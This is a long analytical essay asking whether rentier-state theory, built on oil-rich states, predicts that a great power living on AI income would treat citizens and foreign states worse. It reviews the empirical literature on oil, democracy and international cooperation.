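# Rentier-State Theory and the Foreign Policy of an AI-Rich Hegemon

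## What is a rentier state, and why compare an AI-rich great power to one?

A rentier state is one whose government gets most of its income from rents, usually from abroad, rather than from taxing its own population. The standard examples are the oil exporters of the Persian Gulf. Economists and political scientists developed rentier-state theory from 1970 on to explain such countries. According to the theory, such a government has less reason to answer to its citizens because it does not need their money.

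Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the theory. They expect AI systems to earn much of the income that people's work earns today, and they worry about governments that could live on that income. They worry mostly for those governments' own citizens, but the same reasoning might apply between states. A hegemon is a state far stronger than any other in the international system, and an AI-rich hegemon would draw most of its wealth from AI systems it owns or controls. Such a country might need little from trade, allies or foreign workers, and so lose some of its reasons to treat other nations well. Whether this would happen depends partly on how oil money has affected governments and partly on how closely AI income resembles oil income.

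### Rent, and states that live on it

Rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the owner of the well collects $60 of rent, and the well would keep producing without it. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who held that wages and profit help determine a commodity's price, while rent results from it. Every economy contains some rent, and Beblawi does not condemn it in itself.

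The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Mahdavy applied it to countries that regularly receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These rents included oil revenue and the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal. Mahdavy was struck by how little the oil money had to do with what the rest of the domestic economy produced.

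Beblawi's essay, published in a 1987 book that Beblawi edited with the political economist Giacomo Luciani, sets stricter conditions. Rents must predominate in the economy, which Beblawi concedes is a matter of judgment. They must come from outside the country. Only a few people produce them, while everyone else distributes or spends them, and the government is the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted these conditions well. Oil brought in more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their export earnings, but employed only 2 to 3 percent of the labor force. Iraq still fits. Daoud writes in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* that crude oil makes up 97 percent of Iraq's exports and 90 percent of state income, and that the government passes the money on by employing about 40 percent of the workforce at twice the private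 wage. Daoud also counts foreign aid, land sales and the returns on sovereign wealth funds as rents.

The most important condition for the comparison with AI is that the rent comes from abroad. Beblawi insists on this because rent that arises inside a country is only a transfer from somebody else who is producing something. A state that lived on internal rent would still depend on a productive population, whereas external rent can sustain an economy with hardly any productive sector of its own.

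### The tax bargain

Rentier-state theory rests on the claim that a ruler who needs tax revenue has a reason to offer taxpayers something in return, such as secure property or a say in government, because they can hide their wealth, move it or stop producing it. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government*, built a formal model of this bargain with the rise of Western European parliaments in mind. In the model, a government's need for revenue allows particular groups in the private sector to gain control over public policy.

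A small invented example shows the mechanism. The ruler of a farming country collects 20 million coins a year in taxes. By seizing property at will the ruler could take another 3 million a year, but frightened owners would produce less and hide more, and tax receipts would fall by 30 percent, or 6 million. Seizing property leaves this ruler 3 million a year poorer. The ruler of an oil country also has an income of 20 million, but 19 million of it comes from foreign oil buyers and only 1 million from taxes. The same seizures bring in 3 million, the same 30 percent fall in tax receipts costs 300,000, and the ruler ends the year 2.7 million richer. In general, mistreatment pays when

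g > d × T

where g is what the ruler gains by it, d is the share of tax receipts that the ruler loses, and T is the tax receipts. With these numbers the balance tips when T is 10 million, half of the ruler's income. Oil revenue does not appear in the inequality at all. It matters because a ruler who has it can afford to let T be small.

The example counts only money, leaving out rebellion, law and the ruler's own wishes. In it, the ruler stops losing money by mistreating people but gains no motive to mistreat them. Gulf rulers gave a good deal away. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began sharing oil money by having the state buy land from notable families at prices with little relation to the market. Governments in the region went on to provide schooling and health care free or at very low cost. In Beblawi's account, people came to receive these things as a ruler's favor,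 and citizens who paid virtually no taxes demanded much less political participation.

Foreign workers in the same countries had a different experience. They did much of the productive work, yet Beblawi describes them as "part of the labor force but not of the society", and restrictions on them tightened as the oil states grew richer between the 1960s and the 1970s. The country's need for their labor did not secure them better treatment, probably because it needed them as a group, while any one worker was easy to replace and could not withhold the labor of the rest. The same distinction comes up with states that supply a hegemon.

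Historians also dispute whether the tax bargain explains representative government. Boucoyannis examined cases in which central powers began weak and social groups bargained from strength. Parliaments should have developed there if the bargaining account were right, but Boucoyannis found that representative institutions failed. If strong rulers who could compel their subjects did more to create parliaments than needy rulers who had to plead with them, a government's need for revenue is a weaker safeguard than the simple story implies. This objection does not affect the arithmetic of the example, which concerns a ruler's incentive to hold back, not the origin of institutions.

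### How writers on AI took up the idea

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is named after the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to harm a country's politics or economy. Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do most work more cheaply than people, states and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as governments of resource-rich countries neglect citizens whose labor they do not tax. States would collect their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because AI keeps improving and does not run out.

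*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a similar but broader argument. It considers how AI could partly replace three things that citizens contribute to a state: tax revenue, staff for its security forces, and staff for its legal system. The paper uses rentier states as an existing example of what happens when the tax contribution shrinks. AI differs from oil in that it could also replace some of the soldiers and judges whom a ruler with oil money still has to find.

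The comparison is now common enough to appear in tax policy proposals. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses it to argue that governments should tax the use of AI models soon, before they lose the incentive to look after displaced workers. It also lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the free public services that Beblawi described in the Gulf. Writers on AI have mostly adopted a harsher theory than the original, predicting that governments will neglect their citizens, whereas Beblawi described governments that used benefits to keep citizens quiet.

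Other countries play a small part in all of this. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats them mainly as competitors whose pressure makes each state adopt AI faster. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares earlier struggles for national control of oil with "sovereign AI" programs, in which governments try to secure their own AI infrastructure with help from suppliers such as the chip company NVIDIA. It focuses on the position of the countries that depend on those suppliers, not on how AI income would affect the leading state's incentives.

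### Putting other nations in the taxpayers' place

Treating other states well can mean keeping agreements, accepting binding rules, refraining from force and coercion, or sharing benefits. A state can do some of these without the others. For example, a hegemon might give away medicines that its AI systems designed but refuse to let any international court rule on its conduct. No great power has ever done all four perfectly, so the relevant comparison is with how the same country would have behaved without AI income.

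The extension from citizens to foreign states then runs as follows.

1. A hegemon gets things from other states that it could not get as cheaply alone, such as goods, labor, investment, customers, military bases and help against rivals.
2. Other states can withhold some of these if the hegemon breaks its promises or threatens them, so mistreating them has a price.
3. AI replaces what they supply, or makes the hegemon rich enough to do without it.
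4. The price of mistreating them falls, and one reason for restraint weakens.

The inequality from the tax example still applies if T stands for the yearly value of other states' cooperation and d for the share they would withdraw. But foreign states differ from taxpayers in at least two ways. They have armies and can side with a rival, which a farmer cannot do. And a ruler has to govern the population, if only to prevent a revolt, while a hegemon can ignore a distant country it has no use for. The hegemon may therefore be more likely to ignore other states than to plunder them.

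A larger difficulty is that oil states depend on foreigners. They can do without taxing their own citizens because foreign customers pay them. Their record is therefore fairly direct evidence about governments that don't need their taxpayers, but it applies only by analogy to a government that can do without the rest of the world.

As early as 1987, Beblawi argued that Gulf governments used aid to other Arab states much as they used handouts at home, "to buy allegiance or rather avoid trouble". By his account, the aid went to those who might cause trouble. After Egypt made peace with Israel at Camp David and lost influence over Arab opinion, the oil states stopped financing it and paid Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which were more assertive. Rents did not make these governments indifferent to their neighbors, but their countries were small and their neighbors could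 hurt them, whereas a hegemon would have much less to fear.

*Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, comes closest to stating the extension explicitly for AI. Leicht argues that Americans have two protections against the companies and officials who control AI: they vote, and the tax revenue from AI goes to a government they elect. The 193 countries without a developer of the most advanced AI have neither protection. Leicht expects them to keep growing in absolute terms while losing the economic and political leverage that makes a stronger country listen to them. The essay assumes rapid AI progress and American dominance, and it does not draw on rentier-state theory. The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued, also without that theory, that automation makes the United States less dependent on other countries. Nobody appears to have tested the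 extension on either AI or oil exporters as a stand-in.

### Three arguments that are easy to run together

People who worry about an AI-rich hegemon may have any of three mechanisms in mind. Each depends on different assumptions, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

The self-sufficiency argument is that AI replaces foreign goods and labor, so the hegemon loses little by alienating other states. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* offers a reason to take the premise seriously. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate stay in the same ratio, but if growth speeds up as an economy expands, an early lead widens, and the leader in AI could outgrow all other countries without attacking anyone. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points to what poorer countries would lose. Industrialization in countries such as South Korea and China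 depended on cheap foreign labor being worth a great deal to rich countries.

For the argument to work, AI and robots would have to make most of what the hegemon now imports, at a cost close to the import price. The hegemon would also have to supply its own minerals and chips and need little foreign help in matters such as defense. Such a country would fail Beblawi's test for a rentier state, since its income would arise at home. Beblawi thought every internal rent required a productive class. The comparison survives only because that class would consist largely of machines, which make no demands.

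The seller's-leverage argument assumes the opposite situation, in which the hegemon lives partly by selling AI abroad and other states must buy, so it gets market access and investment without making concessions. This is much closer to oil, because the rent is external. The argument requires that there be few sellers and that buyers have no good substitute and cannot combine against the seller or build their own systems in time. Some rationing has already happened. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group in April 2026, the initial list included no firm or government outside the United States, and Washington intervened when the company planned to widen access, as Leicht recounts. The episode shows that the United States can withhold AI, but because the officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, it is little evidence of whether the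 United States would do so to extract concessions.

Seller's leverage is also limited, because a country that depends on export income can risk offending any one customer but not losing all of them. The more the hegemon needs its sales, the less self-sufficient it is, so the arguments from seller's leverage and from self-sufficiency cannot both fully apply to the same income.

The domestic-autonomy argument holds that rents make leaders less dependent on their citizens, who then restrain foreign policy less. Leaders could pursue a reckless policy even if foreign states remained as useful as ever to the country as a whole, because the citizens it harmed would have no way to punish them. The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the government must capture the AI income, which initially goes to companies. Second, citizens must use their influence, while they have it, in favor of restraint.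 That is far from certain, since voters sometimes want tariffs or wars that their leaders would prefer to avoid. Third, rents must make a government less accountable at home. This is the original claim of rentier-state theory, and the statistical evidence on oil and democracy is contested.

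## Does income from rents make governments less accountable at home?

Rentier-state theory gives reason to expect AI money to change how a great power treats foreigners only if oil money makes governments less accountable to their own people. Researchers have published hundreds of studies on this domestic claim since 2001, and most support some version of it. The version that has held up best is narrower than the one writers on AI tend to repeat.

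### Oil and dictatorship across countries

Until the late 1990s the theory rested mainly on studies of single countries, most of them in the Middle East. To test whether it held elsewhere, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries year by year from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries with larger fuel exports relative to GDP scored lower on Polity, an index of how democratic a country's institutions are.

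An oil-rich country might score low on democracy because oil made it less democratic, or because oil helped a dictatorship that arose for other reasons to survive. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that Ross's early study blurred these possibilities. Exports were also a poor measure of oil wealth, because they make a poor country look richer in oil than it is. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, notes that Nigeria exported more oil than the United States although it produced less per head, because Americans used their own.

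Many later studies used the value of oil production per head instead. Ross reviews this work and concludes that oil's most robust effect is to keep autocracies from becoming democracies. Since 1960, no authoritarian country with a high oil and gas income has successfully become a democracy. Oil also makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, so the two effects might cancel out. The studies Ross cites on this point disagree with each other, but a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy overall.

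Minerals other than oil do not show the same pattern, and researchers disagree about why, which makes it harder to extend the theory to AI. Copper and gold also earn rents, so if they do not entrench dictators, rent cannot be the whole explanation. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, cite Ross's suggestion that oil differs from mining because it needs much capital and few workers, so less of the income reaches ordinary people. AI income would probably share that feature, but nobody has established that it explains the difference between oil and other minerals.

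### Two centuries of data

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, some of which nobody can measure. For example, a weak state might both remain authoritarian and fail to develop any industry besides oil. In a comparison between countries, oil would then appear to cause authoritarianism that actually resulted from the state's weakness.

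One study compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil harms democracy, a country's Polity score should fall as its reliance on oil rises. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only 8 seemed to fit this prediction. In 19, the score tended to rise with resource income, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical models covering 163 countries also showed no sign that resource income harms democracy.

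Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected to judging a country only against its own past when the rest of the world is changing. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more over the same period, a gap that a study of resource-rich countries alone would miss.

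They also objected to treating two centuries as a single period. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person a year. Even then, foreign companies kept most of the rent. That changed when governments across the developing world nationalized their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

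Oil appears to have hindered democratization mainly after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 per head are counted as producers. Andersen and Ross also found a negative effect in Haber and Menaldo's own models when they let the effect of oil change around 1980.

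This reply is convincing about the missing comparison group but less convincing about the cause. Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove that nationalization explains the change, because the data on it are too poor. Their estimates are also small and depend on the date chosen for the break. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per head lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Andersen and Ross expect the effect on autocracies to be larger, since these averages include democracies, where oil seems to have little effect.

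If the argument about nationalization is right, oil had little effect on politics as long as companies kept the rent. This matters a good deal for AI, because AI income also goes to companies first.

### How much depends on the Middle East

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but doubt that there is a general oil curse. They point out that since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democracies while those in the Middle East have remained firmly authoritarian. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and only some in Southeast Asia became democracies. In their view, researchers have mistaken the results of particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern.

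Part of Smith and Waldner's case is that they see survivorship bias in the example of the small monarchies on the eastern shore of the Arabian Peninsula. A list of today's states leaves out those that larger neighbors absorbed. If oil affected which small monarchies stayed independent, counting only the survivors exaggerates the link between oil and monarchy. After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a political curse, and they suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

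How persuasive this is depends partly on which countries count as rich in oil. Smith and Waldner point to Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers that became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Ross classes Mexico's oil wealth as modest, and lists Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia as oil-rich countries outside the Middle East that had made no transition to democracy. Still, one of Andersen and Ross's comparisons follows eleven countries that were significant producers from 1960 on. Six of them border the Persian Gulf, so a regional explanation could account for much of the result. Schmoll and Swenson still see no consensus in the field in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*.

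The Arabian Peninsula had no peasantry or class of large landlords, and hardly any state institutions before the mid-twentieth century, so little could hold a ruler in check when oil money arrived. A democratic hegemon, by contrast, would already have courts, parties, a free press and a tax office when the AI income came in.

### What the government lives on

Most of these studies measure how much oil a country produces, but the theory is about where its government gets its revenue. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested the theory more directly with a new dataset that separates taxes from non-tax revenue, most of which comes from natural resources. Their main analysis covers about 155 countries from 1990 to 2010. They found that more non-tax revenue is associated with less democracy. They report that this holds when they exclude the Middle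 East and North Africa, which counts against a purely regional explanation.

They also estimated a country's yearly chance of changing its type of government. The table gives their figures for a typical developing country. The ten-year column compounds the yearly chance for autocracies.

| Non-tax revenue as a share of GDP | Chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy within a year | The same within ten years | Chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy within a year |
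|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.2% | 35% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 4% | 2.1% |

An autocracy with little non-tax revenue has roughly a one in three chance of becoming a democracy within a decade. If its non-tax revenue equals a fifth of GDP, the chance is about one in 25, though this estimate is imprecise. Among democracies, the differences associated with non-tax revenue are smaller and could easily be random.

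The size of the effect is very uncertain. Taxes make up 91 percent of government revenue in Senegal and 22 percent in Nigeria. Prichard and colleagues estimate that moving from Senegal's share to Nigeria's lowers a country's democracy score in the long run by about 80 points out of 100 using one method and by 14 using another. They also found that changes in democracy help predict later changes in revenue, so part of the relationship probably comes from politics affecting taxes.

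Their results suggest that the tax bargain is only part of the explanation. Non-tax revenue had a fairly consistent negative effect on democracy, while the evidence that taxation promotes democracy was mixed. In the earlier example of the two rulers, rents mattered only because they allowed taxes to be small, but in the data they seem to matter directly as well, presumably because a ruler can spend them on supporters and police.

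### Do people who pay taxes demand more?

The tax bargain assumes that people hold a government to a higher standard when it spends their money. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, tested this with Americans recruited online. Each "citizen" was paired with a "leader" who controlled $2 of their joint money. The leader could keep it or put any of it into a common pool, which grew by half before the two split it equally. Citizens could pay 5 cents to take 50 cents from a leader whose choice they disliked, and Sjursen measured their demand for accountability by their willingness to do so.

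Sjursen varied the source of the $2. In one version it was a windfall that went straight to the leader, as oil money does. In another, both players earned it by sorting pictures, received it as pay and then lost it to a 50 percent tax. Sjursen also ran a version in which the players' work produced the money but they never held it, and one in which they received a windfall and then paid it over as tax.

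The main analysis covers 739 citizens. The largest contribution that they would still punish averaged 30 percent of the money in the pure windfall version and 37 percent when they had both earned and held it. The effect is small, at 0.19 standard deviations, and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Neither earning the money nor holding it made a significant difference alone, and Sjursen concludes that both are needed. That conclusion is uncertain, because the estimate for holding money without earning it was 0.13 standard deviations, not far below 0.19, and two earlier experiments in Uganda found an effect from holding it alone.

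Leaders did not behave significantly better when they controlled tax money. The experiment therefore supports the theory's claim that taxed citizens demand more, but not its claim that rulers respond. Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the claim about citizens. Sjursen describes a field experiment by Weigel in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where residents went to more town hall meetings in neighborhoods where the government had tried to collect property tax.

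If AI took over most paid work, citizens might live largely on unearned payments from the state and pay some of the money back in tax. Sjursen compares the version of the experiment in which people hold unearned money to Alaska, where residents receive a yearly dividend from oil revenue.

The theory also predicts that people who receive cheap fuel and pay little tax will be less inclined to ask for a say in government. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* (2024) tests this in Algeria during the Hirak, a nationwide protest movement seeking regime change. The researchers surveyed 9,721 Algerians online and used interactive questions to teach some of them about the country's high fuel subsidies and low taxes. On average, those who learned about them rated the government's performance more highly, but their demands for representation, such as their intentions to join protests, did not change. But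 the effects varied with wealth, as rich respondents became much more supportive of the regime while poor ones in some cases became much less so.

The experiment changed what respondents knew but not what they received. They had lived with cheap fuel for years, which may have shaped their expectations long before the survey. Even so, the result counts against the simple idea that citizens give up political rights in exchange for benefits, since many Algerians apparently approved of the benefits and still wanted a say in government.

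### Why repression gets cheaper

Rents can protect a ruler without winning anyone over. The political scientists Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young argue that a government loses less revenue through repression when its income does not come from citizens. Killing, jailing or terrorizing people disrupts their work and so lowers tax receipts, much as seizing property did in the earlier example.

Rents also pay for police and soldiers. Mahdavy observed in 1970 that oil money helped governments coerce dissidents as well as bribe pressure groups. Governments with more money for repression do not necessarily repress more, and some oil rulers have relied more on generous welfare. Ross lists spending on repression as one of several possible reasons why oil prolongs autocracy, but the evidence does not yet show which are correct.

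The argument applies only partly to foreign policy, because foreigners pay the hegemon no taxes, and if it uses violence against them, it can lose only their trade or other cooperation.

### When the country is already a democracy

Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships, while the likeliest AI-rich hegemon, the United States, is a democracy. Ross finds that studies of oil's effect on democracies disagree. Some report that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others conclude that it can help bring them down under certain conditions, such as in low- and middle-income countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to determine oil's effect, especially outside the rich countries. Smith and Waldner note that oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

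Judging by the estimates of Prichard and colleagues, a democracy seems to run a greater risk of breaking down when it stops taxing its people than when it acquires other income on top of taxes. A democracy that raised only 20 percent of its revenue from taxes had about a 7 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, against less than 1 percent for one that raised 90 percent. The uncertainty around the 7 percent figure is wide. Both figures assume an income of about $2,700 per head, and richer democracies were more durable in the same estimates.

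Political institutions can make rents less likely to weaken a government's capacity to tax. In a study of 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015, Masi and colleagues found that rents from oil and other geographically concentrated resources were associated with a weaker capacity to raise taxes, except where institutions placed effective limits on the executive. A parliament that audits the budget, for example, can object when a government neglects its tax system. Even with such limits, rents may still reduce tax revenue. Masi and colleagues cite a study of American states in which each extra dollar of resource revenue lowered other revenue by 25 cents.

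At that rate, a government would need a great deal of rent before it stopped needing taxpayers. The ruler in the earlier example began with 20 million coins in taxes, and seizing property became profitable once taxes fell below 10 million. It would take 40 million in rents, twice the original budget, to reduce taxes that far. Unlike oil, AI could also shrink the wages that governments tax, so less rent would be needed to reach that point.

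Rents can also weaken elections without ending them. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe found that in American states, as far back as the late 1920s, oil and coal rents went with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Smith and Waldner call this surprising because private companies owned the oil and coal, and the rents did not flow directly to the state. These states are probably the closest case to a democratic hegemon with private AI companies. In Brazil, according to research that Ross summarizes, a 10 percent rise in federal transfers to municipalities went with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that federal auditors detected. The transfers also attracted less educated candidates for mayor. Another Brazilian study found that oil windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, but only in the short run.

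All of these places kept holding elections. But American states and Brazilian towns, unlike a hegemon, have a national government above them, with courts and auditors that a local incumbent cannot control.

Rents alone are therefore unlikely to turn a democratic hegemon into a dictatorship. But if its democracy failed for some other reason, rents would make the failure hard to reverse. Suppose that democracies break down at a rate of 1 percent a year whatever their revenue. In the figures from Prichard and colleagues, autocracies with little non-tax revenue become democracies at 4.2 percent a year. A spell of autocracy then lasts 24 years on average, and over the long run the country is a democracy about 80 percent of the time (4.2 divided by 5.2). With non-tax revenue at a fifth of GDP, autocracies become democracies at only 0.44 percent a year, so the average spell lasts about 230 years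 and the country is a democracy only about 30 percent of the time. This is not a forecast for the United States, because the rates are for developing countries and would not stay constant for centuries. It does show that rents could greatly reduce the time a country spends as a democracy without making its democracy any more likely to fail.

The domestic-autonomy argument therefore applies most strongly to a hegemon that has already stopped being a democracy. While it remains one, its citizens can still remove leaders whose foreign policy they dislike, although AI rents may make incumbents harder to vote out. This helps other nations only if those citizens want a more restrained foreign policy.

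## Do oil exporters cooperate less with other states?

How a government treats its own citizens is only indirect evidence of how it will treat foreign countries. *Oil and International Cooperation* (Ross and Voeten, 2015) looked at foreign relations more directly and found that oil exporters bind themselves to other states less than other countries do. This study comes closest to testing whether rentier-state theory extends from citizens to foreign states. But accepting binding rules is only one part of treating other states well, and the study does not measure whether oil exporters keep their promises, attack their neighbors or share their wealth.

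Oil exporters rely on foreign trade, finance and workers, so they ought to have a large stake in the institutions that keep goods and money moving across borders. Yet Turkmenistan and Equatorial Guinea have kept to themselves politically, while Iran, Venezuela and Saddam Hussein's Iraq openly defied international rules. The two political scientists set out to explain this discrepancy.

A state that joins an international institution or accepts a court's authority gives up some freedom of action, which is called a sovereignty cost. Most governments accept some of this loss because binding commitments help them attract foreign investment and get other countries to lower trade barriers. According to Ross and Voeten, oil exporters get investment and market access anyway. They can therefore be expected to stay out of organizations that can tell them what to do, but they have no particular reason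 to avoid organizations that rarely enforce their rules. For example, 12 of the world's 37 net oil exporters belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which sets export quotas but rarely enforces them.

### Counting commitments

Ross and Voeten measured oil dependence as a country's net exports of oil and gas divided by its total exports, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with several measures of cooperation for about 176 countries from 1970 to 2005 or 2006.

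The main measure is the number of intergovernmental organizations a country belongs to, grouped by how much sovereignty members give up. "Minimal" organizations exist only on paper or cannot compel their members to do anything. "Costly" organizations can make decisions that bind members, and some, such as the European Union (EU) and the Arab League, have ways of coercing them.

They also used Voeten's index of how far a country has agreed in advance to let international courts and similar bodies rule on its conduct. It runs from 0 to 100. A country scores higher if it accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, for example, but loses part of that credit if it attaches reservations. The KOF index of political globalization, also a 100-point scale, is broader and combines memberships, treaties, United Nations missions and embassies.

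The analysis uses country and year fixed effects to test whether a country makes fewer commitments than its own average when its oil dependence is high, after subtracting the worldwide trend. Location, colonial history and other factors that stay constant within a country therefore cannot produce the result. Subtracting the trend also answers Andersen and Ross's objection to judging a country only by its own past.

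The table's middle column gives the predicted change when a country goes from exporting no oil to exporting only oil. The last two columns come from a model that also controls for income, population and trade. In that model, a major oil exporter is a country that gets at least half of its export earnings from oil.

| Measure | Average | From no oil to all-oil exports | Becoming a major oil exporter | Becoming a democracy |
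|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal organizations | 19.2 | −0.02 (no clear effect) | −0.79 | +0.01 (no clear effect) |
| Costly organizations | 30.7 | −0.91 | −0.92 | +0.36 |
| Acceptance of jurisdiction (0 to 100) | 26.7 | −7.34 | −3.76 | +1.62 |
| Political globalization (0 to 100) | 48.8 | −6.27 | −3.11 | +1.54 |

The effect on memberships is small. The largest possible change, from no oil to nothing but oil, goes with a loss of about one costly membership out of 31, and a one-standard-deviation rise in oil dependence goes with a loss of about 0.3. The effect on acceptance of courts is more substantial, since 7.34 points is more than a quarter of the average country's score.

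Ross and Voeten stress that the effect of oil is at least as large as that of democracy, which earlier researchers had treated as a main reason why states join organizations. The comparison is correct but less impressive than it sounds, because becoming a democracy adds only about a third of a costly membership. However, a simple count probably understates what is at stake, because it gives the EU the same weight as any other costly organization. Norway's decision to stay outside the EU therefore lowers its total by just one.

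One result does not fit the theory. Becoming a major oil exporter is associated with 0.79 fewer minimal memberships, a larger proportional drop than for costly ones. Ross and Voeten note that this result is not consistent across their models, and it does not appear in the middle column. If it is real, oil exporters may be less active in diplomacy generally, rather than weighing how costly each organization is.

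### How solid is the finding?

The result does not depend on the Middle East. When Ross and Voeten left out the region's fifteen states, the estimated loss of costly memberships grew from 0.88 to 1.28. This strengthens the finding, because much of the evidence on oil and democracy may come from that region. They also added oil exports to another research team's model, which examines each pairing of a country with an organization it could join. Oil exporters were still less likely to join, so a shortage of organizations in their regions cannot explain the result.

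Cause and effect could still run the other way, because a government that refuses to protect investors may drive away other industries while the oil companies stay, and so become more dependent on oil. To reduce this problem, the study repeats the analysis with the value of oil and gas produced per head, which depends less on how the rest of the economy is doing. Production below about $100 per head a year does not reduce cooperation. Above that level, predicted membership declines, but judging by the rounded coefficients, it does not fall below that of a country with no oil until production is worth some thousands of dollars per head. The finding therefore applies mainly to countries that produce a great deal of oil.

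*The globalization of resource rich countries* (2013), a conference paper, made the most direct challenge, responding to a 2011 draft before the final version appeared. It objected that resource-rich countries have joined and even founded a growing number of international organizations. It argued that membership helps leaders stay in office by making them look legitimate and giving them someone to blame, and it found that this benefit was greater where resource rents were higher. Both papers could be right, because a leader can gain legitimacy from an organization that demands little, and a country can join more organizations each decade while falling behind the rest of the world. But the 2013 paper does show that an oil-rich government may have reasons to join that are unrelated to investment or trade.

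The data for Ross and Voeten's study are public, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a full rebuttal. The finding rests on this one careful study with several internal checks, which is much less evidence than the hundreds of studies on oil and democracy provide.

### Investment without guarantees

A foreign company that has drilled a well or built a refinery cannot move it. The host government can then raise taxes, change the regulations or seize the property, and investors who expect this stay away. Governments can reassure them by agreeing in advance to arbitration by an outside body. Several studies cited by Ross and Voeten find that countries that sign investment treaties or join trade agreements attract more foreign investment.

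Oil exporters seem to need less of this reassurance, partly because oil can be so profitable that investors accept a high risk of losing their investment. From 2004 to 2011 Venezuela, under President Hugo Chávez, expropriated 1,087 private companies, including operations of ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. Yet in 2011 private and state-backed firms made major new investments in Venezuelan oil. The government later vowed to ignore an arbitration ruling in ExxonMobil's favor, and it withdrew from the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID).

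Importing countries also support risky investments to secure their supplies. Between 2000 and 2009, state-owned companies from China, India and Malaysia invested heavily in Sudan's oil fields while its government was fighting an insurgency and facing international sanctions. Their investment helped Sudan triple its oil production.

Investment outside the oil industry matters less to oil exporters because of what economists call Dutch disease. A boom in resource exports pushes up wages and the value of the currency, which makes the country's other products too expensive to sell abroad. By one estimate, each extra dollar of resource revenue reduces other exports by 75 cents. The government therefore has little reason to court foreign manufacturers, and it can pay for much of what it wants at home with oil revenue.

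Ross and Voeten tested the explanation on about a thousand bilateral investment treaties. Such a treaty usually has a home country, where most of the investors are based, and a host country, where they invest. Allee and Peinhardt had already recorded whether each treaty gave ICSID no role in disputes, made it one option among several, or made it the only place for international arbitration. A host country gives up the most control when ICSID is the only option.

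Hosts that depended on oil exports accepted weaker ICSID clauses. The estimates imply that the odds of a stronger clause were between a third and two fifths lower for a host that exported only oil than for one that exported none. Oil exporters showed no significant reluctance when they were the home country and the treaty mainly restricted the other country. Hosts were more likely to accept ICSID when both countries were major oil exporters, perhaps because neither had an advantage over the other.

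An AI-rich hegemon might behave similarly. Investors would probably accept weak legal protection in exchange for a share in very profitable AI companies, so the hegemon would not need to offer them an international court. It might still promote courts and treaties that restricted other countries, and might accept limits on itself only when dealing with another AI power. This is probably a more realistic prediction than a general withdrawal from international rules.

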